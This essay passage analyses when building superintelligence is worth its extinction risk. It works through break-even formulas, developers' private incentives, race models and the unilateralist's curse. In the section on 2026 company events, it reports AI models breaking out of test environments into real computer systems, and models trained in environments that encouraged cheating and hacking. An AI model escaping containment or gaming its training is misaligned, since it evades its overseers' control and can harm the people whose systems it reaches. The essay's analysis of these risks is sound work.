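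Soares and Yudkowsky respond that the sick and dying would have a better chance without a rush to superintelligence. Gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI built for narrow medical purposes can make progress in the meantime, and people who die too soon could have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them. They believe that superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone, and if they're right, even a small chance of revival is better. But if the risk were 10%, superintelligence would offer a 90% chance of a cure, and there is little reason to think these methods could match that.

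Brain preservation could justify a longer wait even if it might not work. A person with an even chance of revival loses only half as much by dying before the launch, so each year of delay does half as much harm. Replying to readers who raised this point in comments on his post, Bostrom agreed that progress in brain preservation or anti-ageing medicine would be a reason to wait. He doubted that either could be relied on, since almost nobody signs up for preservation and longevity research has been slow. In his more detailed model, if ordinary medicine had already ended ageing, the best pause at a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3.

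### Using the same rule again

If only people now alive matter, the harm from delaying superintelligence by a year is roughly the share of them who die in that year. That share is close to 1%, so they should accept an extra 1% risk of extinction to get superintelligence a year earlier. Critics reply that a society that applied this rule consistently would probably destroy itself. If it took a 1% risk every year, it would be more likely than not to be extinct after 69 years and would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century.

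This objection assumes that people would have to keep gambling. If superintelligence ended ageing and disease, few deaths would be left to prevent, so people would have no reason to take the same risk the following year. Someone who wants to live for a thousand years should also avoid repeated gambles where possible, because they are likely to lose one. The rule is therefore less self-destructive than the 37% figure suggests, provided that one success is enough.

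A more troubling version of the objection needs only one gamble per generation. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose the Romans had found a button with a 10% chance of giving them all 1,400 more years and a 90% chance of killing everyone on Earth. If only their own remaining years counted, they should have pressed it, and probably none of us would exist. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the exclusive focus on present people, all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated moral view and wanted to find out what it implies.

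### People who don't exist yet

Delaying superintelligence destroys its benefits for people who die before it arrives, but only postpones them for humanity as a whole. If a cure for ageing arrives in 2076 instead of 2036, someone who dies in 2050 never gets it. For humanity as a whole, the later cure is almost as good, because people can use it for as long as humanity lasts, whereas extinction would deprive everyone of it.

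Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, shows how much the expected loss grows when future people are counted. If releasing a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Bostrom once conservatively estimated that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. Including those lives raises the expected loss from 8,000 to 10 billion.

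About 170,000 people die each day. If success would end all these deaths, removing the one-in-a-million risk is worth a delay of about 68 minutes when only present people count (8,000 deaths) and about 161 years when future people count as well (10 billion deaths). Treating every death as equally bad is crude, but no reasonable adjustment would close a more than millionfold gap.

Häggström has little trust in either calculation, partly because of the general problem of multiplying tiny probabilities by vast values. He has also come to see future people as an impractical detour in arguments about AI, since AI may kill everyone we know by 2030. But leaving future people out is harder than he suggests, because he puts the current risk well into double digits, and Bostrom's models show that a risk of that size can be worth taking if only the lifespans of present people matter.

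Leaving out future people need not be selfish. According to the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Someone who dies of cancer in 2040 loses decades of life, but when a person is never conceived, nobody exists to suffer a loss. People who hold this view may make great sacrifices for strangers, but they see no point in creating happy people while so many existing people need help.

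This view may also be closer to what most people believe. One defender in the comments pointed out that birth rates are falling almost everywhere and that political debate is nearly always about the living. They also cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who got a plain question about human extinction did not judge it uniquely bad. An opponent replied with a case in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily to the end. No one dies early, yet most people would surely think this was terrible. This is a serious problem for the strictest version of the view, in which only the length and comfort of present lives matter. A version that also counts people's wishes can handle the case better, since many people now alive want grandchildren, or want humanity to continue after they're gone. Häggström makes a similar point against Bostrom, whose models leave such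 wishes out.

On an intermediate view, we should also count the children who will be born over the next few decades if nothing goes wrong. They would add billions of people to the toll of a catastrophe, but not the quadrillions that produce Häggström's larger figure. Counting these children favours more caution without making every other consideration irrelevant.

Even modest concern for later generations makes the waiting times much longer. Another commenter recalculated Bostrom's model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away. By then the risk would be about 6%, and people could still expect to live for around 1,000 years. If they would give up half, the wait is at least 28 years in every case the commenter considered.

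### Whether something else would kill us first

If humanity's survival matters most, the main drawback of waiting is that another disaster may happen before superintelligence can prevent it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, came to this argument after first offering a different reason for taking the risk. His blog post *Should GPT exist?* (2023) defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. (An existential catastrophe means extinction or a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.) He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%. By the break-even formula, someone with that parameter values knowing the answers at about 2% of everything humanity already has.

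The 2% was therefore the risk Aaronson would accept for knowledge, such as the true theory of quantum gravity, and not for cures or protection. Later in the same post, he adds that he was pessimistic about climate change, war and the survival of democracy long before the recent progress in AI, and wants to see whether AI can help. Häggström reads these dangers as Aaronson's reason for the 2%. Aaronson doesn't quite define it that way, but they are probably a better reason for accepting the risk than curiosity is, because protection from nuclear war is worth something to everybody, while someone who dies to satisfy Aaronson's curiosity gets nothing in return.

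Aaronson uses nuclear power as an example of the harm refusal can do. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were protecting the world by opposing nuclear power, but he argues that they increased our dependence on fossil fuels and so helped cause climate change. The example shows that stopping a frightening technology can be a serious mistake, but a country that turned down nuclear reactors can still build them later, while nobody can reverse an extinction.

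In his follow-up post *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson separates the risk he would accept from the risk he expects. He estimates a 2% or so chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century at far more than 2% even without AI. If only survival counts, these estimates make going ahead roughly neutral or slightly favourable, and he concludes that research should proceed with extreme caution.

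However, the chance that AI could save us from another danger is a reason to hurry only if that danger would arrive before a later, safer AI could deal with it. An AI built in 2060 could still help prevent a nuclear war in 2090. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and to increase it when the risk from AI is relatively low. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against the danger of waiting. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept even more.

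The table compares humanity's interest with that of people now alive. It assumes that all other dangers together carry a 10% chance of extinction per century, or about 0.1% a year, and that the AI risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. The reasoning is the same as in Bostrom's model, but for humanity the table maximises the chance of survival instead of years of life.

| What waiting costs | Yearly rate | Press when the risk falls to | Wait |
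|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Deaths of people now alive, at today's rate | 0.8% | 6% | about 11 years |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | about 28 years |

The last wait depends on a guess about the other dangers. If they posed a 1% risk of human extinction each year, the wait would shrink to about 8 years. If that risk stayed at 0.1% but safety research removed only a hundredth of the AI risk each year, the wait would grow to about 74 years, and most people now alive would be dead by then.

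## The developer's private gains and losses

The waiting times in the last table apply if whoever holds the button wants the best result for humanity, or at least for everyone now alive. But a developer may care most about their own career, fortune and life. In that case, S in the break-even formula is the value of the developer's own life without the AI, and H is its value with the AI.

If success would make that life a tenth better, the developer's private break-even risk is about 9%. At that risk, the expected number of deaths is about 730 million, and the developer's own share is less than a tenth of one death. The rest is an external cost, meaning harm to people other than the one who decides. Laws often deal with external costs by making whoever causes them pay damages, but after an extinction there would be nobody left to sue or to collect.

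If nobody else gained anything from success, pressing the button would be worthwhile overall only if the expected deaths stayed below a tenth of one death, which means a risk below about one in 80 billion. The conflict comes from unequal gains, and the size of the death toll wouldn't create it on its own. Extinction would kill everyone, including the developer, so if success improved every life by the same proportion, the developer would want to stop at the same risk as everybody else.

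| Improvement in the developer's life | Improvement in everyone else's | Developer's break-even risk | Humanity's break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 9% | 1 in 80 billion |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 9% |

In the last row, the developer is too cautious. A real developer could be in this position, because a billionaire already has good medical care and gains little from cheaper goods. The table counts only people now alive. Adding future generations would lower humanity's figures but not the developer's.

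### What the founders stand to gain

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, each of its seven founders held about 1.3% of the company, worth about $24 billion, according to Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*. Each also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. All seven have pledged 80% of their stock to charity, though the pledge isn't legally binding.

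Jones's utility function gives a rough idea of how much risk more money could justify. Suppose a founder spends 1% of $24 billion a year, which is 6,000 times the average American's consumption. Multiplying that spending by ten would justify a risk of only about 0.002% with a gamma of 2, but about 14% with log utility. Money was a better reason to take a risk in 2021, when the founders started the company and were not yet billionaires.

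Money may still matter a lot to their staff. With a gamma of 2, an employee who spends $200,000 a year and could spend ten times as much should accept a risk of up to about 2.6%, more than a thousand times the founder's limit. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each* reports that holders of employee stock options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September.

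The founders also want influence over the technology, and they have kept it through a special share that gives them 50.1% of the company's voting power. Extra money soon stops improving a rich person's life, but there is no obvious reason why extra power would stop doing so.

An October 2025 open letter to Anthropic's founders estimates the odds of these prizes. Its author imagines running an AI company and gives a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2030, which includes a 7.5% chance of human extinction and a 10% chance that the winner of the race becomes a permanent world dictator. The author would be that dictator in only a third of those cases, or 3.3% overall. The author also gives a 25% chance of becoming a trillionaire while the race continues, but would refuse the deal. By these estimates, extinction is more than twice as likely as the author ruling the world, and a dictatorship under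 somebody else is about twice as likely (6.7%).

The letter compares only how likely the outcomes are, but whether a gamble is worth taking also depends on how good or bad they are. If we ignore the money and assume that life under another person's dictatorship is no worse than life now, the deal is worth taking for anyone who would find ruling the world more than 3.3 times as good as their present life. Most people probably wouldn't, but people who start AI companies may be different.

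The letter also mentions immortality as a motive but leaves it out of the odds. If only the dictator got Bostrom's 1,400 years, a founder with 40 years left would live 82 more years on average by taking the gamble. A cure for ageing is therefore a much stronger selfish reason to press the button than money is, and the founders share that reason with everyone else.

### When the harm comes later

The calculations so far assume that catastrophe would come at once and cancel the developer's gains. If it took decades, the developer could enjoy the money and status first. AI Impacts gives this as one reason people with normal values might build systems they know to be dangerous. Its 2022 analysis, mostly by the researcher Katja Grace, suggests that in many scenarios the harm would come decades after the decisions that caused it.

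Suppose a developer has 40 years left to live, and pressing the button would immediately make their life 10% better. The break-even risk of extinction is 9% if the catastrophe would come immediately, 12% if it would come after 10 years, 18% after 20 years and 36% after 30 years. If it would take 37 years, a purely selfish developer should press the button even if extinction were certain, because 37 improved years are worth slightly more than 40 ordinary ones.

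Many developers no longer expect long delays. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers only the next decade, and over that period the delay adds at most three percentage points to the selfish limit.

In the AI Impacts analysis, the model of a developer who weighs a 1% risk to humanity's future against a career doesn't depend on a delay before extinction. Immediate extinction would also end the developer's career, but including that raises the expected loss only from 10% of a career to 11%, so the developer's own death barely affects the decision when the risk is small.

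In the other main example, a customer can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The customer believes that the AI has bad motives and that giving work and money to such systems is slowly taking control away from humanity. They care about this, but one more client makes very little difference, so they hire the AI and save $9,900.

Suppose, for illustration, that each client adds a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction. If clients value their own lives at the usual $10 million, the risk each one adds costs that client $1, which is trivial next to the $9,900 saved. But if a million people reason this way, the total risk is nearly 10%, and each of them has saved $9,900 while taking on a risk worth about $1 million. The developer needs only to sell a product that people want, and the customers' decisions to buy it create most of the danger.

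### Developers would die too

An obvious reply is that human extinction would be just as bad for the people building AI as for everyone else. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, made this argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), and he expected developers to be careful as a result. He guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even if people worried about the long-term future made no extra effort to prevent it.

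Shah thought the popular comparison with nuclear deterrence was misleading. A nuclear threat works because the weapons would hurt the other side, whereas an AI that escapes control would destroy its builder as well. He was somewhat worried about a race in which the United States and China each believed the winner would take everything. But extinction would still be worse than losing, so he didn't expect either side to ignore safety entirely.

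His optimism depended more on his prediction that AI would improve gradually. It would then fail in small ways before it could fail in fatal ones, and he expected researchers to fix the causes instead of hiding the symptoms. Without such warnings, developers' strong wish to survive would be much less useful. He put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week.

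Shah is right about the motive, and the table above already includes it. The private break-even risk is 9% rather than 100% because the developer would die too. But that motive gives developers too little reason to pay for safety. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives on average. If Anthropic's seven founders would each give up their whole fortune to escape certain death, they should together be willing to pay 1% of what they own for this precaution, which is about $1.7 billion, or $21 per life saved. Founders who cared only about their own survival would turn down anything more expensive, even though governments routinely spend hundreds of thousands of times as much to save one life.

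### How people go ahead anyway

Shah's argument also assumes that developers see the danger accurately and respond to it. Soares and Yudkowsky dispute this in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website. They point out that inventors have often harmed themselves. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe.

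The heads of AI companies are different because many of them openly say that their work might kill everyone. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest several reasons why they carry on, one of which is that people in the field have got used to the risk. Engineers aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, and Hubinger's figure is ten thousand times higher. Anaesthetists for decades tolerated a death rate that simple monitoring later cut a hundredfold. That example shows how a profession can get used to avoidable deaths, but it doesn't really answer Shah, because the people who died were the patients rather than the anaesthetists.

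Optimism about one's own project is a better answer. Someone who thinks the problem is easy is more likely to start a company than someone who thinks it is hopeless, so founders will tend to be optimists even if people's estimates are right on average. Soares and Yudkowsky say they spoke to many of the founders beforehand, and that almost all had seen the arguments that superintelligence would be lethal. In the formula, such founders use a p that is too low, so their wish to survive doesn't lead them to avoid a danger they don't believe in.

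A 10% or 25% risk isn't especially low, which is a problem for the theory that developers are engaged in wishful thinking. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that some executives don't really feel what they say. Warning that AI might end the world could bring them attention, funding and a reputation as visionaries, and they could repeat the warning without imagining their own children dead. This may be true of some founders, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a low estimate counts as evidence of wishful thinking and a high one as evidence that the speaker doesn't mean it.

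A few people reject Shah's starting point because they don't think extinction would be so bad. Soares and Yudkowsky quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would really be so terrible if AIs killed us all and took our place. For someone who values that outcome almost as much as the present, the break-even risk is close to 100% for any real improvement. Elon Musk took a stranger position in June 2025, saying that AI would probably be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. He had also decided that it was coming with or without him.

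### What the companies did in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested Shah's prediction. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Mint's *World has to work together* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company had mistakenly trained its models in some environments that encouraged cheating and hacking. Shah had expected roughly this pattern, a non-fatal failure followed by a search for its cause.

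Development continued, though. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the papers for its share sale, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the same papers that the company won't slow down alone. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the rest of its plan for pacing AI development depends on other companies joining in. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

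So the companies take precautions, but mostly ones that let them keep their position. Developers who care mainly about their own lives and fortunes would behave this way, but so would well-meaning developers who believe somebody else will build the AI if they don't, so these events are not evidence for one motive over the other.

Shah now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he still held that AI systems with catastrophically wrong goals are plausible but not what we should expect by default. But he described AI companies less reassuringly than he had in 2019, saying that they do care about safety but that outsiders should think of them as apathetic. A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage others, so a company can make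 only a few safety improvements at a time. If that's right, a company won't necessarily be careful even if everyone there wants to survive.

### What Coxon gave up

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is some of the best evidence against the common suspicion that developers talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Resigning cost him money, and he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value.

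Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, when a Stanford professor asked him why, he agreed that they were blood money and replied, "I like money, bro". He added that he would donate them if he thought it would change anything. The AI lawyer's client reasons the same way. Coxon plainly cares about extinction, but giving the shares away would cost him a lot and wouldn't noticeably reduce the risk.

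Coxon described different failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped what was at stake, which fits the idea that developers don't feel their stated beliefs. At Anthropic, he said, people understood the danger but thought they had to get there first. In the television interviews covered by Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026), he described engineers there soberly discussing whether next year's AI could produce a virus that kills everyone. He said he fully believed that Amodei was acting on his principles, and he blamed competition for forcing companies to cut corners. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety.

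In a personal post that Nolan quotes, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. This counts against the theory of motivated belief. If people played down the danger to protect their wealth, senior staff should be the least worried, since they usually own the most stock. Marks's claim is one manager's impression, and senior staff may be more worried simply because they know more. But it suggests that at Anthropic, at least, self-deception isn't the main reason people keep building.

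### Whether anyone is doing the calculation

People often treat the odds that developers quote as the p in the button argument. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and he has elsewhere given a range of 10% to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. If he meant extinction and decided by expected value, he would need to think success would make the world up to a third better. But his words also cover lesser disasters, so his estimate for extinction may be lower. Hubinger's figure is for extinction, and for him the required improvement is at least 11%.

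Other estimates are too vague to decide whether to press the button. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". A former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team said more than 10% and less than 90%. At 10%, success has to be only 1.11 times as good as the present to justify pressing, but at 90% it has to be ten times as good. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that inside AI companies, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology.

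None of these developers has published an estimate of how much better success would be than the alternative, or of the risk at which they would stop. Amodei comes closest when he points out that his figures leave a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine, but that is only the probability of success. He has since argued for asking which choices would lower the probability of catastrophe instead of concentrating on a single estimate of it, according to Newsbricks' *Anthropic CEO backs AI safety, urges industry to slow down*.

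Amodei also gives a reason for continuing that the simple gamble leaves out. In the interview that Mint reports, he said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed and wanted the industry to slow down, but that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology and make a bad outcome very likely. On this view, refusing to press doesn't preserve the present situation, because S already includes the risk from a button in someone else's hands. We therefore can't infer from his 25% how much danger he would accept if he were the only person who could build the technology.

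## Rival developers and repeated gambles

If Amodei is right that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of AI, what a developer should do depends on what its rivals will do. The break-even formula has only one person and one button, so it can't account for rivals. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models the situation as a game and shows how rivals can end up accepting a risk that each would refuse if it had no rivals.

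### Why rivals take more risk

In Polborn's game, two or more developers each decide how loosely to restrict their AI. Looser restrictions make an AI more powerful and so more likely to beat the others, but beyond some level of looseness it kills everyone. Nobody knows where that level is. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest AI that anyone builds. A developer's expected utility is

(1 − F) × (xᵢ^α / sum of every developer's x^α) × πᵢ − F

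where xᵢ is how loose its own AI is, F is the probability of catastrophe and πᵢ is the value it puts on winning. Losing is worth 0 and catastrophe −1. The exponent α sets how decisive a technical lead is. If one of two rivals has an AI that is 10% more powerful, it wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30.

A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival can catch up without adding any risk, because the rival has already set the risk for everybody. So they all end up equally loose. They stop only at a level where the developer keenest to win no longer gains by going further, and the caution of the others makes no difference. Economists call this an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. When risk rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn's formula for the lowest equilibrium risk simplifies to

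p = (N − 1)απ / [(N − 1)απ + N(N + π)]

where N is the number of developers and π is the value that the keenest one puts on winning.

Suppose π is 0.1 for everyone, as it was for the developer in the previous section whose life would be 10% better after success. Such a developer should accept a risk of at most 9%, even if taking it guaranteed victory. But with one equally keen rival and an α of 30, the equilibrium risk is 42%, even though each developer has only an even chance of winning.

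Both developers would be far better off if neither competed. If catastrophe is worth 0, losing 1 and winning 1.1, each gets about 0.61 on average when both compete. Even certain loss to a rival who took no risk would be worth 1. But a developer can't get that result by holding back alone, because it would still face the 42% risk from its rival. It would also give up its chance of winning, so its average would fall to 0.58.

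The 42% is also the best the developers can expect. It is always an equilibrium too for all of them to be as reckless as possible, since none can make the world safer by being stricter than the rest. Polborn notes that they could avoid this worst case if they chose in turn and could see the earlier choices.

### Two rivals or ten

An older model has different implications for how many developers there should be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions range from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is also the probability that its AI is safe. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0, so at an enmity of 1,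 losing to a team that builds a safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative, where n is the number of teams and μ is the range of their capabilities. The table sets μ and e to 1, so dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability. For Polborn's game, π is again 0.1.

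| Developers | Polborn, α = 3 | Polborn, α = 30 | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 7% | 42% | 50% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% | 80% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% | 90% |

(The zero for a lone developer in Polborn's game comes partly from an omission. He gives a more powerful AI no use except beating rivals, so a developer without rivals has no reason to take any risk. One that expected AI to cure its own diseases would take some.)

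The columns move in opposite directions because the two models differ in what happens to the losers' AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI matters, so a team with nine equal rivals has a 90% chance that its own carelessness will never hurt anybody. In Polborn's game, every developer's AI gets built, and the least careful one can kill everyone whether or not it wins. Extra rivals therefore don't make carelessness safer for the careless developer, but they do make a small lead less likely to win.

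The present market, where several companies have similar models, looks more like Polborn's game. A sudden jump to superintelligence by one company would look more like the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The difference matters because they recommend encouraging teams to merge. Merging five developers into two lowers the risk from 80% to 50% in their model but raises it from 32% to 42% in Polborn's.

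Their advice to reduce hostility is safer because in both models developers take less risk when they care less about winning. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, reducing the enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk of disaster from 50% to zero.

### If a rival will press anyway

Developers often justify pressing by saying that somebody else will do it if they don't. Suppose that pressing carries a 10% risk because of a flaw that any sufficiently powerful AI would share. A developer who is 90% sure that a rival will press can lower the total risk only from 10% to 9% by refusing. It may therefore hold itself responsible for just one percentage point, which a 1.1% improvement in its own life would justify, instead of the usual 11%. If the rival reasons the same way, everyone faces the full 10% risk, but the two developers together take responsibility for only two percentage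 points of it.

The risk a developer adds depends on the flaw and on the rival. Each AI in the table carries a 10% risk unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption | Total risk if the developer refuses | Total risk if it presses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw, rival certain to press | 10% | 10% |
| Shared flaw, rival 90% likely to press | 9% | 10% |
| Separate flaws, rival certain to press | 10% | 19% |
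| Separate flaws, rival presses only in response | 0% | 19% |
| Developer's AI carries a 5% risk and prevents the rival from pressing | 10% | 5% |

The last row is the most flattering to AI companies, and several of them began with similar reasoning. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI then grew out of distrust of OpenAI. But the reasoning in that row holds only if the safer developer prevents the other from pressing the button, and so far each new company has added a competitor without removing one.

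A new competitor may also make the others hurry. Amodei says Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its responsible practices, partly because good recruits choose employers with such practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race there too. If so, Anthropic is partly in the fourth row, and it causes some of the risk it attributes to its rivals.

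American developers mention China more than any other rival. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese labs are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven American methods and use some of the same training data. If American labs held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead, though probably not eliminate it. These are estimates about untried policies, but they suggest that the speed of Chinese progress depends partly on what American companies do.

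Sometimes the rival isn't pressing the button at all. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, believed they were racing Germany. Polborn quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister. Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't promise a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. By Speer's account, this contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb.

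### One wrong judgement is enough

Too many developers may press the button even if none are competing. Suppose the gamble is bad and five developers care only about humanity, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that pressing is worthwhile. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one presses is about 41%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The probability of a mistaken press is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now each person's chance of error and N is the number of people, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Even if the group's average judgement is excellent, the most optimistic member decides whether the button is pressed. Auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated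 the item's value.

One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. He thought they could do little harm and would provide a touch of home. The rabbits overran large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person who thought it was a good idea.

The 41% figure depends on the developers' errors being independent. AI developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they will share many mistakes. If they shared all of them, the figure would stay at 10%. On the other hand, founders of AI companies tend to be optimists, so their chance of wrongly deciding to press the button may be higher than 10%.

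A developer who knows about the curse can allow for it without talking to the others. It should ask how good pressing the button is likely to be if everyone else has considered the same gamble and declined. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which an action is as likely to be good as bad, and each person's estimate of its value has a typical error of one unit. Someone deciding alone should act whenever the estimate is above zero. With two people, each should act only above 0.54 units, and with four, only above one unit. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people wrongly take the curse to apply to everyone who can act alone, when it mainly affects those who ignore their own fallibility. That's a fair correction, but the head of an AI company who has raised billions of dollars to build something is badly placed to conclude from rivals' hesitation that the company is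 wrong.

Voting would help more. If at least three of the five developers had to agree before anyone pressed, the chance of a mistaken press would drop from 41% to under 1%, again assuming independent errors. Requiring all five to agree would make mistaken presses rarer still, but it would also block good gambles more often. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good gamble, at least one would block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count such vetoes, familiar from the United Nations Security Council, as part of the same curse.

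*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support conformity. Plenty of valuable things began with one person ignoring everyone else. But we can't learn much from history about unilateral acts that might cause extinction, because if one had, we wouldn't be here to count it.

### A small risk at every release

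Even a lone developer with perfect judgement faces a growing total risk if it presses the button repeatedly. Häggström makes this point about Aaronson's Faust parameter. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Humanity would have a 49% chance (0.98³⁵) of surviving 35 such releases and a 13% chance of surviving 100. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2% would require each release to carry a risk of at most about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

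These figures treat every release as a fresh gamble. In Polborn's game, a level of looseness that hasn't caused a catastrophe is safe, and another AI at the same level adds no risk. Real releases are somewhere in between. A slightly improved chatbot shares most of its dangers with the previous version, which people have used without causing human extinction, so 2% for each minor update is far too high. A model that can do things no earlier model could is closer to a fresh gamble. Häggström's warning therefore applies best to large advances in capability, and counting every product release as a new gamble exaggerates the risk.

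### Double or nothing

Cowen's double-or-nothing gamble for a second Earth is the extreme case of repetition. After Bankman-Fried considered a single round, Cowen asked what would happen if he kept playing. With a 51% chance of doubling, each round multiplies the average number of Earths by 1.02 and the chance that any Earth remains by 0.51.

| Rounds | Earths if every round succeeds | Average number of Earths | Chance that anything is left |
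|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.22 | 1 in 840 |
| 35 | 34 billion | 2.00 | 1 in 17 billion |

The average keeps rising because the prize in the one surviving case grows slightly faster than the chance of reaching it shrinks. Someone who maximises the expected number of Earths has as much reason to play the 36th round as the first, so they never stop, and their chance of keeping anything approaches zero. Bankman-Fried answered that they might instead end up with an enormously valuable existence. That is possible after any finite number of rounds, but anyone who never stops will lose everything with probability 1.

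Scott Alexander uses gambles like this against risky AI development in "Kelly Bets on Civilization", a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The Kelly criterion is a rule for how much of your money to stake on a favourable bet. If you double your stake with a probability of 51% and lose it with a probability of 49%, you should stake the difference, which is 2% of what you have. This choice of f maximises

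0.51 log(1 + f) + 0.49 log(1 − f)

where f is the fraction you stake. Each loss then costs only a fiftieth of your money, so you can keep playing and profit from the favourable odds. Alexander thinks that technology in general is a great bet, and that other technologies fail in predictable and limited ways. But a Kelly bettor never stakes everything, and "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%".

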